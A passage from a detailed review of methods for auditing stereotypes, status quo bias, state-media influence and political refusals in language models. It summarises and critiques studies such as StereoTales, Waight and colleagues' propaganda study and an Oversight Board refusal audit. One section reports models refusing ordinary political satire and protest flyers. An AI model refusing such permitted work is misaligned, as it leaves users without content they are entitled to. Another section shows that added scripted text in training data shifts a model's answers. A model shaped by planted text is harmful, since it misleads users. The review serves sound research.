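Their results also fit a weaker claim, that pretraining sets the ranking of countries and post-training exaggerates it. Post-trained models give less varied answers in general, as the survey studies found. Suppose a base model names two countries in 10% of its answers each and 40 others in 2% each. If post-training in effect squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, the two leaders go from 20% of the answers to 56%, even though the example answers used in post-training never favoured them. The base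 models already mentioned the US and Japan often. But this can't be the full explanation, because six of the eight post-trained models also named more different countries than their base versions did. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 109 to 174. Counting the countries in OLMo's example answers, which are public, would help to settle the question.

### Stereotypes in 650,000 stories

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of defaults in fiction. Each prompt gives the main character one attribute, such as a low income, and one situation, such as a job interview, and leaves everything else to the model. Combining 79 attribute values with 36 situations produces 2,844 prompts. Native speakers translated the material into ten languages, and 23 recent models wrote one story of about 200 words for every prompt in every language, or roughly 650,000 stories.

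Three language models then read each story and recorded what it revealed about the character on 19 attributes, including age, religion, education and housing. For each model and each pair of attributes, such as income and education, the researchers tested whether the second depended on the first. Where it did, they looked for the particular values responsible, using a measure called lift:

Lift(*a*, *b*) = *P*(*b* given *a*) / *P*(*b*)

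If 15% of all characters have only a basic education, but 39% of low-income characters do, the lift is 0.39/0.15 = 2.6. Le Jeune and colleagues counted an association if it had a lift of at least 2 and was statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests. They found 784 such associations when they pooled the languages, and 1,580 when they added those that appeared only within single languages.

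The researchers recruited 247 people in the UK to judge which associations were harmful. Each person rated 50 associations, so about eight people saw each one. They rated on a five-point scale whether the association reinforces a harmful stereotype and, separately, whether the pattern is common in reality. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4, and 118 of the 784 did. Le Jeune and colleagues list them with the number of models that produced each one. The table gives a few.

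| Attribute in the prompt | What the model filled in | Models | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | Basic education | 23 of 23 | 2.6 |
| Non-binary | Job in the arts | 23 of 23 | 2.9 |
| Conservative | Retired | 23 of 23 | 2.7 |
| Job in business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 of 23 | 8.8 |
| Jewish | Job in business, finance or law | 9 of 23 | 2.4 |
| Administrative job | Woman | 6 of 23 | 2.4 |

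Each model produced 20 to 45 harmful associations, and larger or more capable models did no better. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but encouraging them to write diverse and inclusive characters did not.

Some of these results are more reliable than others. Lift becomes unstable when a value is rare. If a model's stories hardly ever mention religion, a few Jewish bankers are enough to produce a lift of 8.8. In one model, child characters were labelled asexual 117 times as often as characters in general. The most likely explanation is that the models used to extract details from the stories recorded the absence of romance as a sexual orientation. However, Le Jeune and colleagues checked the extraction by hand in English and French and found few invented details.

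The harm label also rests on less agreement than the paper suggests. The paper calls the threshold conservative, but each association had eight raters, so four or five people can decide the result. For example, the link between living in the countryside and being retired counts as harmful, although its average rating was 2.9, slightly on the side of disagreement.

Lift also can't exceed 1/*P*(*b*), which limits its use for detecting normalised views. About 60% of GPT-5.4's characters are women, so no job can have a lift above 1.67 for "woman", and the study would find no association even if every secretary in the stories were female. For the same reason, the method can't detect a default that applies to everyone. If nearly all characters were heterosexual homeowners regardless of the prompt, the lifts would be close to 1. StereoTales measures how models distinguish between groups, so an auditor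 interested in the models' defaults should also look at the plain percentages.

The stereotypes also depended on the language. About half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. French, Italian and Dutch stories shared many harmful associations, which a shared region explains better than a shared language family, since Dutch, unlike the other two, is a Germanic language. English stories tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. In most languages, the models produced fewer harmful associations about the majority group and more about local minorities. An audit in English alone would miss much of this. The raters may also have missed some of it, because all of them lived in the UK and 90% were white, and they may not recognise insults that are obvious to people in Cairo or Delhi.

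### The same policy, existing or new

Raters are also unlikely to flag a view they take for granted. An auditor can get around this by describing the same policy to the model once as already in place and once as a proposal. If the model's answers favour keeping the policy more than introducing it, they treat the status quo as needing less justification.

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested chatbots for status quo bias in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, published in October 2026. ScholarPeer's science news report *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes the design. In one version of a dilemma, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. In the other version, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it.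 The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They gave each one to six chatbots, both as a new plan and as an existing one, with losses from 1% to 100%, and collected 28,800 answers.

The chatbots recommended going ahead in about 70% of cases when the plan already existed and 34% when it was new. ScholarPeer reports an odds ratio of 7.5. The odds ratio calculated from the two averages alone is (0.70/0.30) / (0.34/0.66) = 4.5, so the higher figure presumably comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between scenarios. Differences between chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation.

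A simple tendency to answer "no" could produce much of this result. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which models favoured inaction more strongly than people do, and also leaned towards "no" regardless of the question. A chatbot that said "no" 68% of the time, whatever the question, would introduce a policy in 32% of cases and, when asked whether to repeal one, keep it in 68%. Those numbers are very close to the real ones.

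This explanation works only if the question about existing plans was whether to repeal them, as in the turbine example. The announcement from the researchers' university, *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (University of Waterloo, 2026), instead describes the 70% as "yes" answers to whether to proceed. In that case, a lean towards "no" would have lowered both figures and could not explain the gap. The scenarios came in two phrasings, so comparing the results for each might show how much of the gap depends on the wording.

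Some preference for existing policies is also reasonable. A policy in place has usually survived some scrutiny, and repealing it has drawbacks. People show the same preference, and models may well have learned it from their writing. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large sample of people rated a town layout that favours walking and cycling. Those told it was planned rated it lower than those told it already existed. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) adapts a 1988 experiment in which people divide a budget between car safety and highways. All the models it covers favoured whichever split the prompt described as current, though GPT-4o did so less than the others.

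In all of these tests, the prompt specifies the status quo, so the results reveal a general habit rather than a particular view about birds or highways. To find a normalised view, an auditor could add a third version that doesn't specify whether the practice already exists. For example, if a model's answers about whether farmers should keep hens in cages resemble its answers for an existing practice and not those for a new one, the model is treating caged hens as the status quo without being told.

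The household questions in the Waterloo study are closer to this, because users often didn't say what they already did. The chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than to users in Canada, but in both countries less often than people there buy them. This result is easier to interpret than most defaults because it can be compared with sales figures. Of the recipes the chatbots suggested, 40% were vegetarian or vegan, so about 60% contained meat or fish. Few raters would call a chicken recipe a stance on the use of animals, but it rests on the assumption that eating them is acceptable, much as the remark about the babysitting husband rests on an assumption about whose job childcare is. The researchers saw no strong status quo bias in the recipes, which seems fair because most households in rich countries probably eat meatless dinners less than 40% of the time.

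Direct questions might give a different impression of the same models. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) tested the environmental attitudes of 31 models with a questionnaire. A model can agree in a questionnaire that climate change is urgent and still suggest a petrol car to someone in Toronto, so auditors have to ask models for advice to find out what advice people receive.

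### Association tests in prompts

Association tests give the model something to sort or describe, rather than leaving a detail open as requests for stories or advice do. Early versions measured distances between the lists of numbers a model uses internally to represent words, while newer ones use ordinary prompts.

Most indirect tests are based on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which psychologists use on people. Participants sort words into categories as fast as they can with two keys. In one round, one key might stand for "woman" and "home" and the other for "man" and "office". In the next round, "home" and "office" swap keys. People who associate women with the home are usually slower in the second round, and the difference in time is their score.

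A chatbot's response time reveals little about its associations, so Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, kept the words from the human test but did not time the answers. Their Word Association Test gives a model two labels, such as the names Julia and Ben, and a list of words, such as words about home and the office, and asks it to put one of the labels next to each word. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains the scoring. The score is *p* + *q* − 1, where *p* is the share of home words that the model pairs with Julia and *q* is the share of office words that it pairs with Ben. A model that gives Julia seven of eight home words and Ben six of eight office words scores 0.875 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.625. Random labels score 0 on average, and labelling every word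 "Ben" also scores 0.

The score measures how consistently a model follows a stereotype, not how strongly it holds one. A model gets the maximum score of 1 even if it assigns "Julia" only a slightly higher probability than "Ben" for every home word, and the reverse for every office word, as long as it always gives the more probable name. The model also can't answer that the words fit both names equally. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities disappeared once they offered a neutral option, and the same might happen here. According to the title of the 2026 study, letting the model reason before it answers lowers the scores in some cases.

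The best-known indirect test of language models is a study of dialect that Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues published in 2024. According to Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, the models read sentences with the same meaning in either African American Language or standard American English, and supplied adjectives for the speaker. The adjectives were more negative for speakers of African American Language. When Hofmann and colleagues named the group instead of using its dialect, GPT-4 described African Americans in mostly favourable terms. Many readers concluded that post-training had taught models to hide a prejudice they still had.

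Oldenhof and colleagues tested people and models on the same words from Straattaal ("street language"). This way of speaking Dutch developed in Dutch cities among people from migrant families and uses many words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English, such as *doekoe* for money. The team excluded seven people who had been distracted, which left 83 Dutch participants. They took an Implicit Association Test (IAT) and also rated directly how strongly they linked the words with people of migrant background. The models took the Word Association Test and did the same rating task.

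People made the link strongly in both tasks. The models also made it, and the association was stronger in larger and newer models. The direct and indirect measures agree here, perhaps because there is little reason to hide the association. Straattaal did develop among migrants, and saying so isn't insulting. The study also compared people who use Straattaal with people who don't, but this comparison is less reliable because 21 participants gave different answers about their use before and after the experiment.

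### An indirect task need not reveal an implicit attitude

Oldenhof and colleagues argue that researchers often confuse two distinctions. A test is direct or indirect depending on whether it asks for an opinion. An attitude is explicit or implicit depending on whether the mental process behind it is deliberate or automatic. The two distinctions often line up in people, but people can think carefully during an indirect test and answer a direct question without thinking. Most researchers who study language models call whatever an indirect test finds "implicit". Oldenhof and colleagues keep the word for convenience, but say that for models it describes the method and not a psychological process.

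This objection is right, and it affects the Word Association Test more than the IAT. The IAT uses time pressure to keep participants from deliberating, but a model labelling a word list has no such pressure and may even write out its reasoning first. The IAT is also famous, so a model's training text probably includes a great deal about it, and the model may recognise the word lists. Even a person sorting "kitchen" and "salary" between Julia and Ben at leisure would quickly see what pattern the task invites. Following that pattern shows familiarity with the stereotype but doesn't establish whether the model would act on it.

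Lee and Lai (2025) tried to measure how a model reaches its answer instead of the answer itself. Their paper, *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2026. It studies reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they respond, and uses the length of those steps in place of reaction time. The models sort words under instructions that either fit a common association or reverse it. Lee's explanation for general readers compares the reversed task to driving in a city where green suddenly means stop. In the revised version of the paper, models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b used more reasoning tokens on the reversed task, much as people need more time.

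Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern in some of the tests, apparently because it used tokens to discuss bias when the instructions matched a stereotype. So a high token count can mean that the task was difficult or that the model was being careful, and someone has to read the reasoning to find out which. Even then, the written steps may be an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer.

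### Why direct and indirect measures disagree

Hidden prejudice in models is only one explanation for why the two kinds of measure sometimes disagree, and it doesn't fit every case. Oldenhof and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bui and others in which models associated speakers of German dialects with being uneducated or careless. The association was stronger when the prompt named the dialect than when it only gave examples of it. With African American Language, naming the group had made the descriptions more favourable.

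Uneven post-training could explain both results. Developers have worked hard on how models talk about race, and probably much less on how they talk about Bavarians. StereoTales offers some support for this. Le Jeune and colleagues gave the models the same rating task as the human panel, and the ratings correlated at 0.62. The models rated stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful than people did, and those about income, education, age and religion as less harmful. The differences are small, at most about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, but they appear across developers. Another possible explanation for the German result is that some models didn't recognise the dialect from a few sentences.

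Other disagreements arise because the two methods measure different things. Claude Opus 4.6 gets 99.7% on BBQ, a standard test made up of questions like the one about the courthouse, where the right answer is that the story doesn't give enough information. But it produced harmful associations in StereoTales, as every other model did. These results are compatible because the model can decline to guess on BBQ but has to give the character some job when it writes a story. There is nothing wrong with one character being a poor man who left school early. The stereotype appears only across thousands of stories, and the model writes each one without seeing the others. That also explains how a model can produce associations that it rates as harmful when asked, without concealing anything.

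Hidden prejudice remains the most plausible explanation when a model treats the same person worse because of an irrelevant cue. In Hofmann and colleagues' study, models matched speakers of African American Language with less prestigious jobs even though the meaning of the sentences stayed the same. Bui and others also found that models' associations with German dialects affected simulated hiring decisions. For an employer who uses a model to sort applications, this effect on decisions matters more than whether the association is called an attitude.

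## Testing whether training text causes the output

If a model often gives low-income characters little schooling, the pattern may come from the pretraining text, from post-training or from the wording of the prompt. Finding the same association in the corpus doesn't show that the corpus caused it, since a different corpus might match the model just as well. Researchers can get closer to an answer by tracing an output to documents in the training data, checking whether the model completes phrases it is unlikely to guess, or changing the training data and seeing whether the output changes. Only the last method tests cause directly, but it is expensive, so researchers mostly use it on small models or train a finished model on a little extra text.

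### Finding an answer's wording in the training data

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer from one of Ai2's OLMo models with the model's entire training data. The largest model's data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training examples. The tool uses an index of every position in this text, sorted by the words that follow. To look up part of an answer, the program finds where it would fall in the sorted list, as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. The longest match must be in one of the entries on either side of that place, so the program needs only one lookup for each starting point in the answer. Checking an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds.

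To avoid cluttering the screen, the program keeps only the longest and rarest matches. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each matching span and keeps the spans with the smallest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It then retrieves up to ten documents per span and ranks them by how well their words fit the whole conversation. In one example, a model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the program found the line "I'm going on an adventure" in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

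Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes. The adventure line is also in a Hobbit film, and many pages probably quote it, so removing that one piece of fan fiction from the training data would probably have made no difference. A document can also influence a model without sharing any wording with its output. A model trained on thousands of stories about male surgeons may write another that shares no long phrase with any of them. This is the bigger problem for an auditor of social content, because stances and defaults seldom depend on particular wording.

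*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that when someone renames the variables in computer code, the true source no longer ranks first, because each new name breaks the match into short pieces that many documents share. OLMoTrace beat a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens but fell far behind it on snippets longer than 15. Paraphrasing prose would presumably break up matches in the same way. Matching can therefore miss a document that influenced the output, and a match alone doesn't establish influence.

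An older technique, influence functions, estimates how much each training document changed the probability of a given output. It uses gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect that probability. This comes closer to testing causation, but Liu and colleagues consider it unworkable for training sets of trillions of tokens.

### Miso soup and T-shirts

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) tried to separate what a model has learned about a particular culture from what it produces regardless of culture. They gave the base model OLMo-7B unfinished texts about food, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", and collected 300 completions for each of 110 cultures. They did the same for clothing. The completions named 2,370 different foods and 1,002 garments.

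The researchers then searched Dolma, the model's pretraining corpus, for documents that mention both the item and the culture. To pick out the documents that are mainly about that culture, they calculated

log₂(mentions of this culture / mentions of all other cultures)

A page that mentions Malaysia 12 times and other countries 6 times scores 1 for Malaysia, and a page with those counts reversed scores −1. A document counts as evidence if it scores at least 0 and mentions the item and the culture within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most text the model processes at once. A document that scores between −1 and 0 also counts if the two mentions are no more than two sentences apart.

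The contribution score is the number of such documents divided by the total number of documents that mention the item. Li, Goel and colleagues compared each item's score across the cultures for which the model had named it. They called an item memorised for a culture if its score for that culture was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average, as with miso soup for Japan and pho for Vietnam. They called an item diffuse if the model named it for at least half of the 110 cultures, as with chicken, rice and jeans.

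| | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised, share of different items | 46% | 26% |
| Memorised, share of all answers | 4% | 1% |
| Diffuse, share of different items | 4% | 11% |
| Diffuse, share of all answers | 79% | 91% |

OLMo-7B can name many national dishes, but its answers are mostly chicken and rice. Nearly all the diffuse garments appear at least 1,000 times as often in Dolma as the memorised ones, which suggests that their frequency makes the model less likely to give the specific answer. The cultures that Dolma mentions most also have more memorised foods (rank correlation 0.67). About 42% of the food answers for Mexico were memorised items, compared with none for Trinidad. A diffuse answer isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because a T-shirt is a reasonable guess for almost anyone's clothes.

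The threshold works badly for items that several cultures share. Suppose the model names an item for *N* cultures, *k* of them have equally strong links to it, and the others have none. Each of the *k* then stands √((*N* − *k*)/*k*) standard deviations above the average. If five cultures share a dish, the model has to name it for at least 39 before any of them reaches 2.6. An item named for six or seven cultures can't reach 2.6 even if all the evidence points to one of them. (A separate rule covers items named for five or fewer.)

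In the published examples, the method assigns biryani to India and treats it as a borrowed dish when the model names it for Pakistan, where people also eat a lot of it. It also assigns the hijab to Iran and treats it as borrowed for Saudi Arabia.

A base model has no source for the word "pho" other than its training text, so some of that text must be responsible for the word appearing in its output. Li, Goel and colleagues didn't test the effect of removing documents, so it is unclear which ones mattered and how many it takes. Political opinions are harder to trace than the names of dishes, because a model can put together an answer about a new policy from text about other subjects.

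### Retraining on partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) changed the training text by continuing to pretrain two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, separately on each of six corpora of similar size. Three corpora came from news outlets and three from Reddit, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning corpus from each source. The centrist Reddit corpus came from forums that aren't about politics.

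The researchers measured the result with the Political Compass, an online test of 62 statements that gives an economic and a social score, each from −10 to 10. RoBERTa fills in missing words, so they gave it the sentence "I ... with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree". GPT-2 wrote a response to each statement, and a separate model classified each response as agreeing or disagreeing.

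Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the same direction as the text. The clearest case was RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most of the other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news changed it by 0.64.

Since every version of a model started from the same parameters, the differences between versions must come from the added text or from chance variation in training. Comparing them therefore gives better evidence than any correlation between a corpus and a model. But the comparison doesn't isolate political leaning, because left-leaning and right-leaning forums also discuss different subjects in different styles. Rerunning Pythia with feminine pronouns, as described earlier, is a cleaner design because it changes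 only one feature of the text. Shifts of less than a point also call for caution, because a model's survey answers can depend heavily on wording.

### Scripted news in training data

*State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, is the most thorough attempt so far to trace one kind of text from its source to a chatbot's answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies, five of them about China. They concede that each result has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six. Their argument depends on how well each study rules out the explanations that the others leave open.

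China suits this research because researchers can trace its government's intervention in the media. The Communist Party's Publicity Department sends scripts to newspapers, which print them as their own articles. Earlier work had identified about 530,000 such articles from 2012 to 2022. Waight and colleagues added about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought. They call the combined collection "state-coordinated media".

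In the first study, they searched for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, which has about 189 million documents. They split each text into overlapping sequences of five words and calculated the cosine similarity between documents. If no sequence repeats within a document, the similarity is the number of sequences two documents share, divided by the square root of the product of their totals. For example, two texts of 500 sequences each that share 100 score 0.2, the threshold for a match. Two research assistants read samples of the pairs. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one saw signs of copying in 86% and the other in 95%.

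About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched state-coordinated text. The rate was much higher, up to 24%, in documents that name political leaders or institutions, but not in documents about football or the weather. Waight and colleagues note that there were about 41 times as many matching documents as documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. That comparison is uneven because it counts state text on any site but Wikipedia's text only on its own. When they searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, state-coordinated text was 12 times as common.

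Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches include a biotech company's, a machine manufacturer's and one for reading fiction. Most of the matching pages shared only some passages with a state article. One explanation is that official wording has become the normal way to write about Chinese politics, so a page can match without copying an article. Waight and colleagues think this is probably more common than copying. The 1.64% is therefore a better measure of how far official language has spread than of the number of propaganda articles.

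CulturaX is also not what ChatGPT or Claude was trained on; their training data is secret. The second study therefore tested whether commercial models had memorised the text. The researchers selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, gave the models the first ten words, and compared the completion with the real ending. A phrase counted as memorised if changing less than 40% of the characters would turn the completion into the real ending. By this measure, the five GPT and Claude models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They did no better on common phrases from the rest of CulturaX, although the published examples of those are mostly copyright notices and disclaimers that appear all over the Chinese web.

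A model might complete a phrase simply because official language is easy to predict. But Waight and colleagues estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the other set. The 40% tolerance still lets in some weak cases. In one example, a list of the party's official doctrines, the model correctly finished the long name of Xi's doctrine and then continued differently from the original. It could have learned that name from any serious article on Chinese politics. The models also reproduced some three-sentence passages from scripted articles, which is better evidence that the articles themselves were in the training data.

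### Adding scripted news to Llama 2

A model can memorise a government's slogan without its answers becoming more favourable to that government. In the third study, Waight and colleagues tested whether additional training text changes how favourable the answers are. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model whose training data contained very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 documents and saved a version after every 6,400. To save computing, they updated only a small set of extra parameters. Each version then went through the same post-training on English example answers and answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer of a model that had gone through only the post-training.

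After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about 6 or 7 percentage points. The figure doesn't measure how much more favourable the answers became, but some of the changes were large. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The model retrained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democratic country.

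To test whether Chinese text of any kind would have had this effect on a model with such weak Chinese, the researchers trained other versions on two comparison corpora. One was unscripted news from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length. The other was a sample of CulturaX without state-coordinated text, matched by length. Both made the answers more favourable, but less so than the scripted articles did.

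This is the paper's most informative result. It indicates that the scripts have an effect that neither their subject matter nor their language can explain, but that ordinary Chinese web text also makes a model somewhat more favourable to the government. Some of that text may reflect censorship, which removes criticism before a crawler can collect it, and some may reflect what Chinese people think. Scripted news therefore can't account for all of the difference between a chatbot's Chinese and English answers.

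The experiment also differs from real pretraining because the model was trained on the scripted articles last, and more recent text tends to influence models more. In a commercial model's training data, these articles are scattered among trillions of other tokens. Waight and colleagues therefore claim only to have demonstrated a plausible mechanism. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 and with the example answers translated into Chinese.

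### The same question in two languages

In the third study, the effect was strongest for questions in Chinese. It was weaker in Japanese and weaker still in Korean, which share fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, their answers about China's government should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

The fourth study tested this prediction. The researchers put political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer was which, then chose the one more favourable to China. On average, 75.3% of them chose the answer to the Chinese question. On questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, so the assistants weren't simply drawn to answers that had started out in Chinese.

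When language models did the judging, the figure for China ranged from 69% to 88% across four GPT and Claude models, and was higher for the larger model from each company. The models' answers about Russia and North Korea also tended to be more favorable in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. This fits Chinese state media coverage, which is friendlier to Russia than to the United States, but many ordinary Chinese people may have the same sympathies.

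Because researchers' questions may not resemble the ones people really ask, the fifth study repeated the comparison with 822 prompts that ChatGPT users had written in Chinese and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of which mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. The answers were again more favourable in Chinese. In a separate sample of political prompts from ChatGPT users, half were requests for text for school or work, so a favourable slant could end up in essays and reports under the users' own names. The fifth study doesn't help explain why the answers differ between languages, because it relies on the same comparison as the fourth.

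One rival explanation is that people everywhere write more kindly about their own country in their own language. The sixth study tests this using 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language. China is not one of them, so this is a separate test. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

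The models gave more favourable answers in the local language where the press was less free. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or less favourable in the local language. Patriotism alone wouldn't explain this, because it would predict a favourable shift in Norway as well as in Turkmenistan. The pattern didn't appear when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States and China, so a general difference in politeness between languages is an unlikely explanation.

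But countries without a free press differ from Norway in many other ways. Their languages often have less text online, and developers have probably done less post-training in those languages. People there may also avoid criticising officials in public even when nobody has scripted anything. Only the third of the six studies changes the training text, so only it can separate the effect of that text from these other influences. It covers one country and a small model. Together, the six studies make it likely that state media affect commercial models, but they don't show how much of the difference between languages is due to scripts.

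The main tests also used old models, most of them from 2024 or earlier. Waight and colleagues present replications with newer models on the project's website. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots in this way, although they warn in their paper that some governments may start planting text to do so.

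### State media in 114 languages

The Chinese results leave open how much state media appears in training text in other languages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and FineWeb-2. They selected every page from the websites of outlets listed in State Media Monitor, a database that rates how much control a government has over each outlet. They sorted the outlets into controlled ones, such as Russia's RT, and independent ones, such as the BBC.

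Among English pages from state media, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. State media as a whole shrank from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19%, so controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to about 0.18%.

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled state media | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent state media | 0.22% | 0.01% |

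The share of controlled outlets has hardly grown, while independent public broadcasters have almost vanished. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the sharp change after 2024 to publishers blocking web crawlers, which independent outlets did far more often. They applied the 2025 ratings to every year. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%. Part of the difference comes from the American government's foreign broadcasters, including Voice of America, which the database reclassified as controlled in 2025. The "controlled" label therefore includes some outlets that aren't hostile to the West, and it applies to whole outlets rather than individual articles.

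State-controlled media supply a larger share of the text in languages with little other text, including 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. Independent broadcasters supply similar shares in some other languages, such as 7.7% in Norwegian Nynorsk and 6.8% in Māori. A sharper version of the 37-country study could compare these two groups of languages. If state-controlled media cause the favourable answers, models should favour the government in languages where those media supply a lot of the text, but not in languages where independent broadcasters supply just as much.

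For Chinese, the share is 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The difference makes sense because Li, Haider and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites. Of the matching documents that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX, 12% came from known government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%. The close agreement is a coincidence, since the corpora and lists of sites differ. But both results suggest that counting official websites misses most of the official language in a Chinese corpus. The same may be true for other languages.

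State media can also influence a model's answers without being in its training text. Li, Haider and colleagues gave models articles from a country's state media along with questions about territorial disputes. The answers shifted towards that country's claims, and English-language articles for foreign readers had the strongest effect. An auditor who leaves a chatbot's web search on therefore can't tell whether a slant came from the training text or from a page the chatbot retrieved.

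### Refusals and the role of post-training

In July 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, published a study of refusals that pointed to a different cause. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Board asked ten commercial models, in English, for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these places punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the others.

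Base models don't generally refuse requests, and developers teach them to refuse in post-training. But developers wouldn't have needed to give the models a list of kings to protect. A model could learn from news reports that Thais go to prison for insulting their king, learn from post-training to avoid legal trouble, and refuse a request because of both. Google's Gemini 3 Pro mentioned Thailand's lèse-majesté laws when it declined to make a flyer. The Board says it can't determine the cause, and warns that such explanations don't reliably show why a model behaved as it did.

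The Board also asked whether people should support each government or join a protest against it. When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting governments in permissive places. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places, but often because of the danger to protesters. If state media had biased the models toward restrictive governments, they should have recommended supporting those governments instead. The refusals, at least in English, therefore look more like caution than sympathy for those governments. This reading is tentative because the comparison covers only five places of each kind, which differ in more than their speech laws.

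Caution might also explain some of what Waight and colleagues found. In an example from ABC News, ChatGPT's English answer was that China isn't generally considered a democracy, while its Chinese answer was that this depends on the definition. A judge would rate the Chinese answer as more favourable, but a model could give it either because it had learned from propaganda or because post-training had made it more evasive about politics in Chinese. The Llama experiment avoids this problem, unlike the studies of commercial models, because all the versions it compared had the same post-training.

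Waight and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, whose Chinese developer has to follow Chinese regulations. DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China on 99% of the questions, in English as well as in Chinese. The effect of Chinese training text was strongest in Chinese, while a developer's restrictions can apply in every language, so a slant that is equally strong in both languages suggests that the developer's restrictions are the cause. But DeepSeek's pretraining corpus probably also contains more Chinese than OpenAI's, and comparing two finished products can't separate the two causes. Asking the base and post-trained versions of one open model the same questions in both languages would be more informative. If the base version already favours the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English, post-training can't be the only reason.

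## Comparing word associations with surveys and census records

Tracing an answer to its training text does not show whether the text is a good record of what people believed or how they lived. To find out, researchers compare word associations in text with surveys and census records. Most use word embeddings, which are simpler than chatbots. A researcher can train an embedding on a single newspaper or a single decade of books so it reflects only that text, whereas a large language model also reflects everything else it has learned.

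### Words as vectors

A word embedding turns each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers, typically 300, and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. "Nurse" and "doctor" both appear near "hospital", "patient" and "ward", so a program can detect that they are related without a dictionary. The program starts with random numbers and adjusts them until the vectors predict which words tend to occur close together. The best-known programs are word2vec and GloVe. Their vectors also capture some relationships between words, so subtracting the vector for "England" from the one for "London" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "France" from "Paris".

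The usual measure of how close two vectors **a** and **b** are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(**a**, **b**) = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ *aᵢ*² × √Σ *bᵢ*²)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

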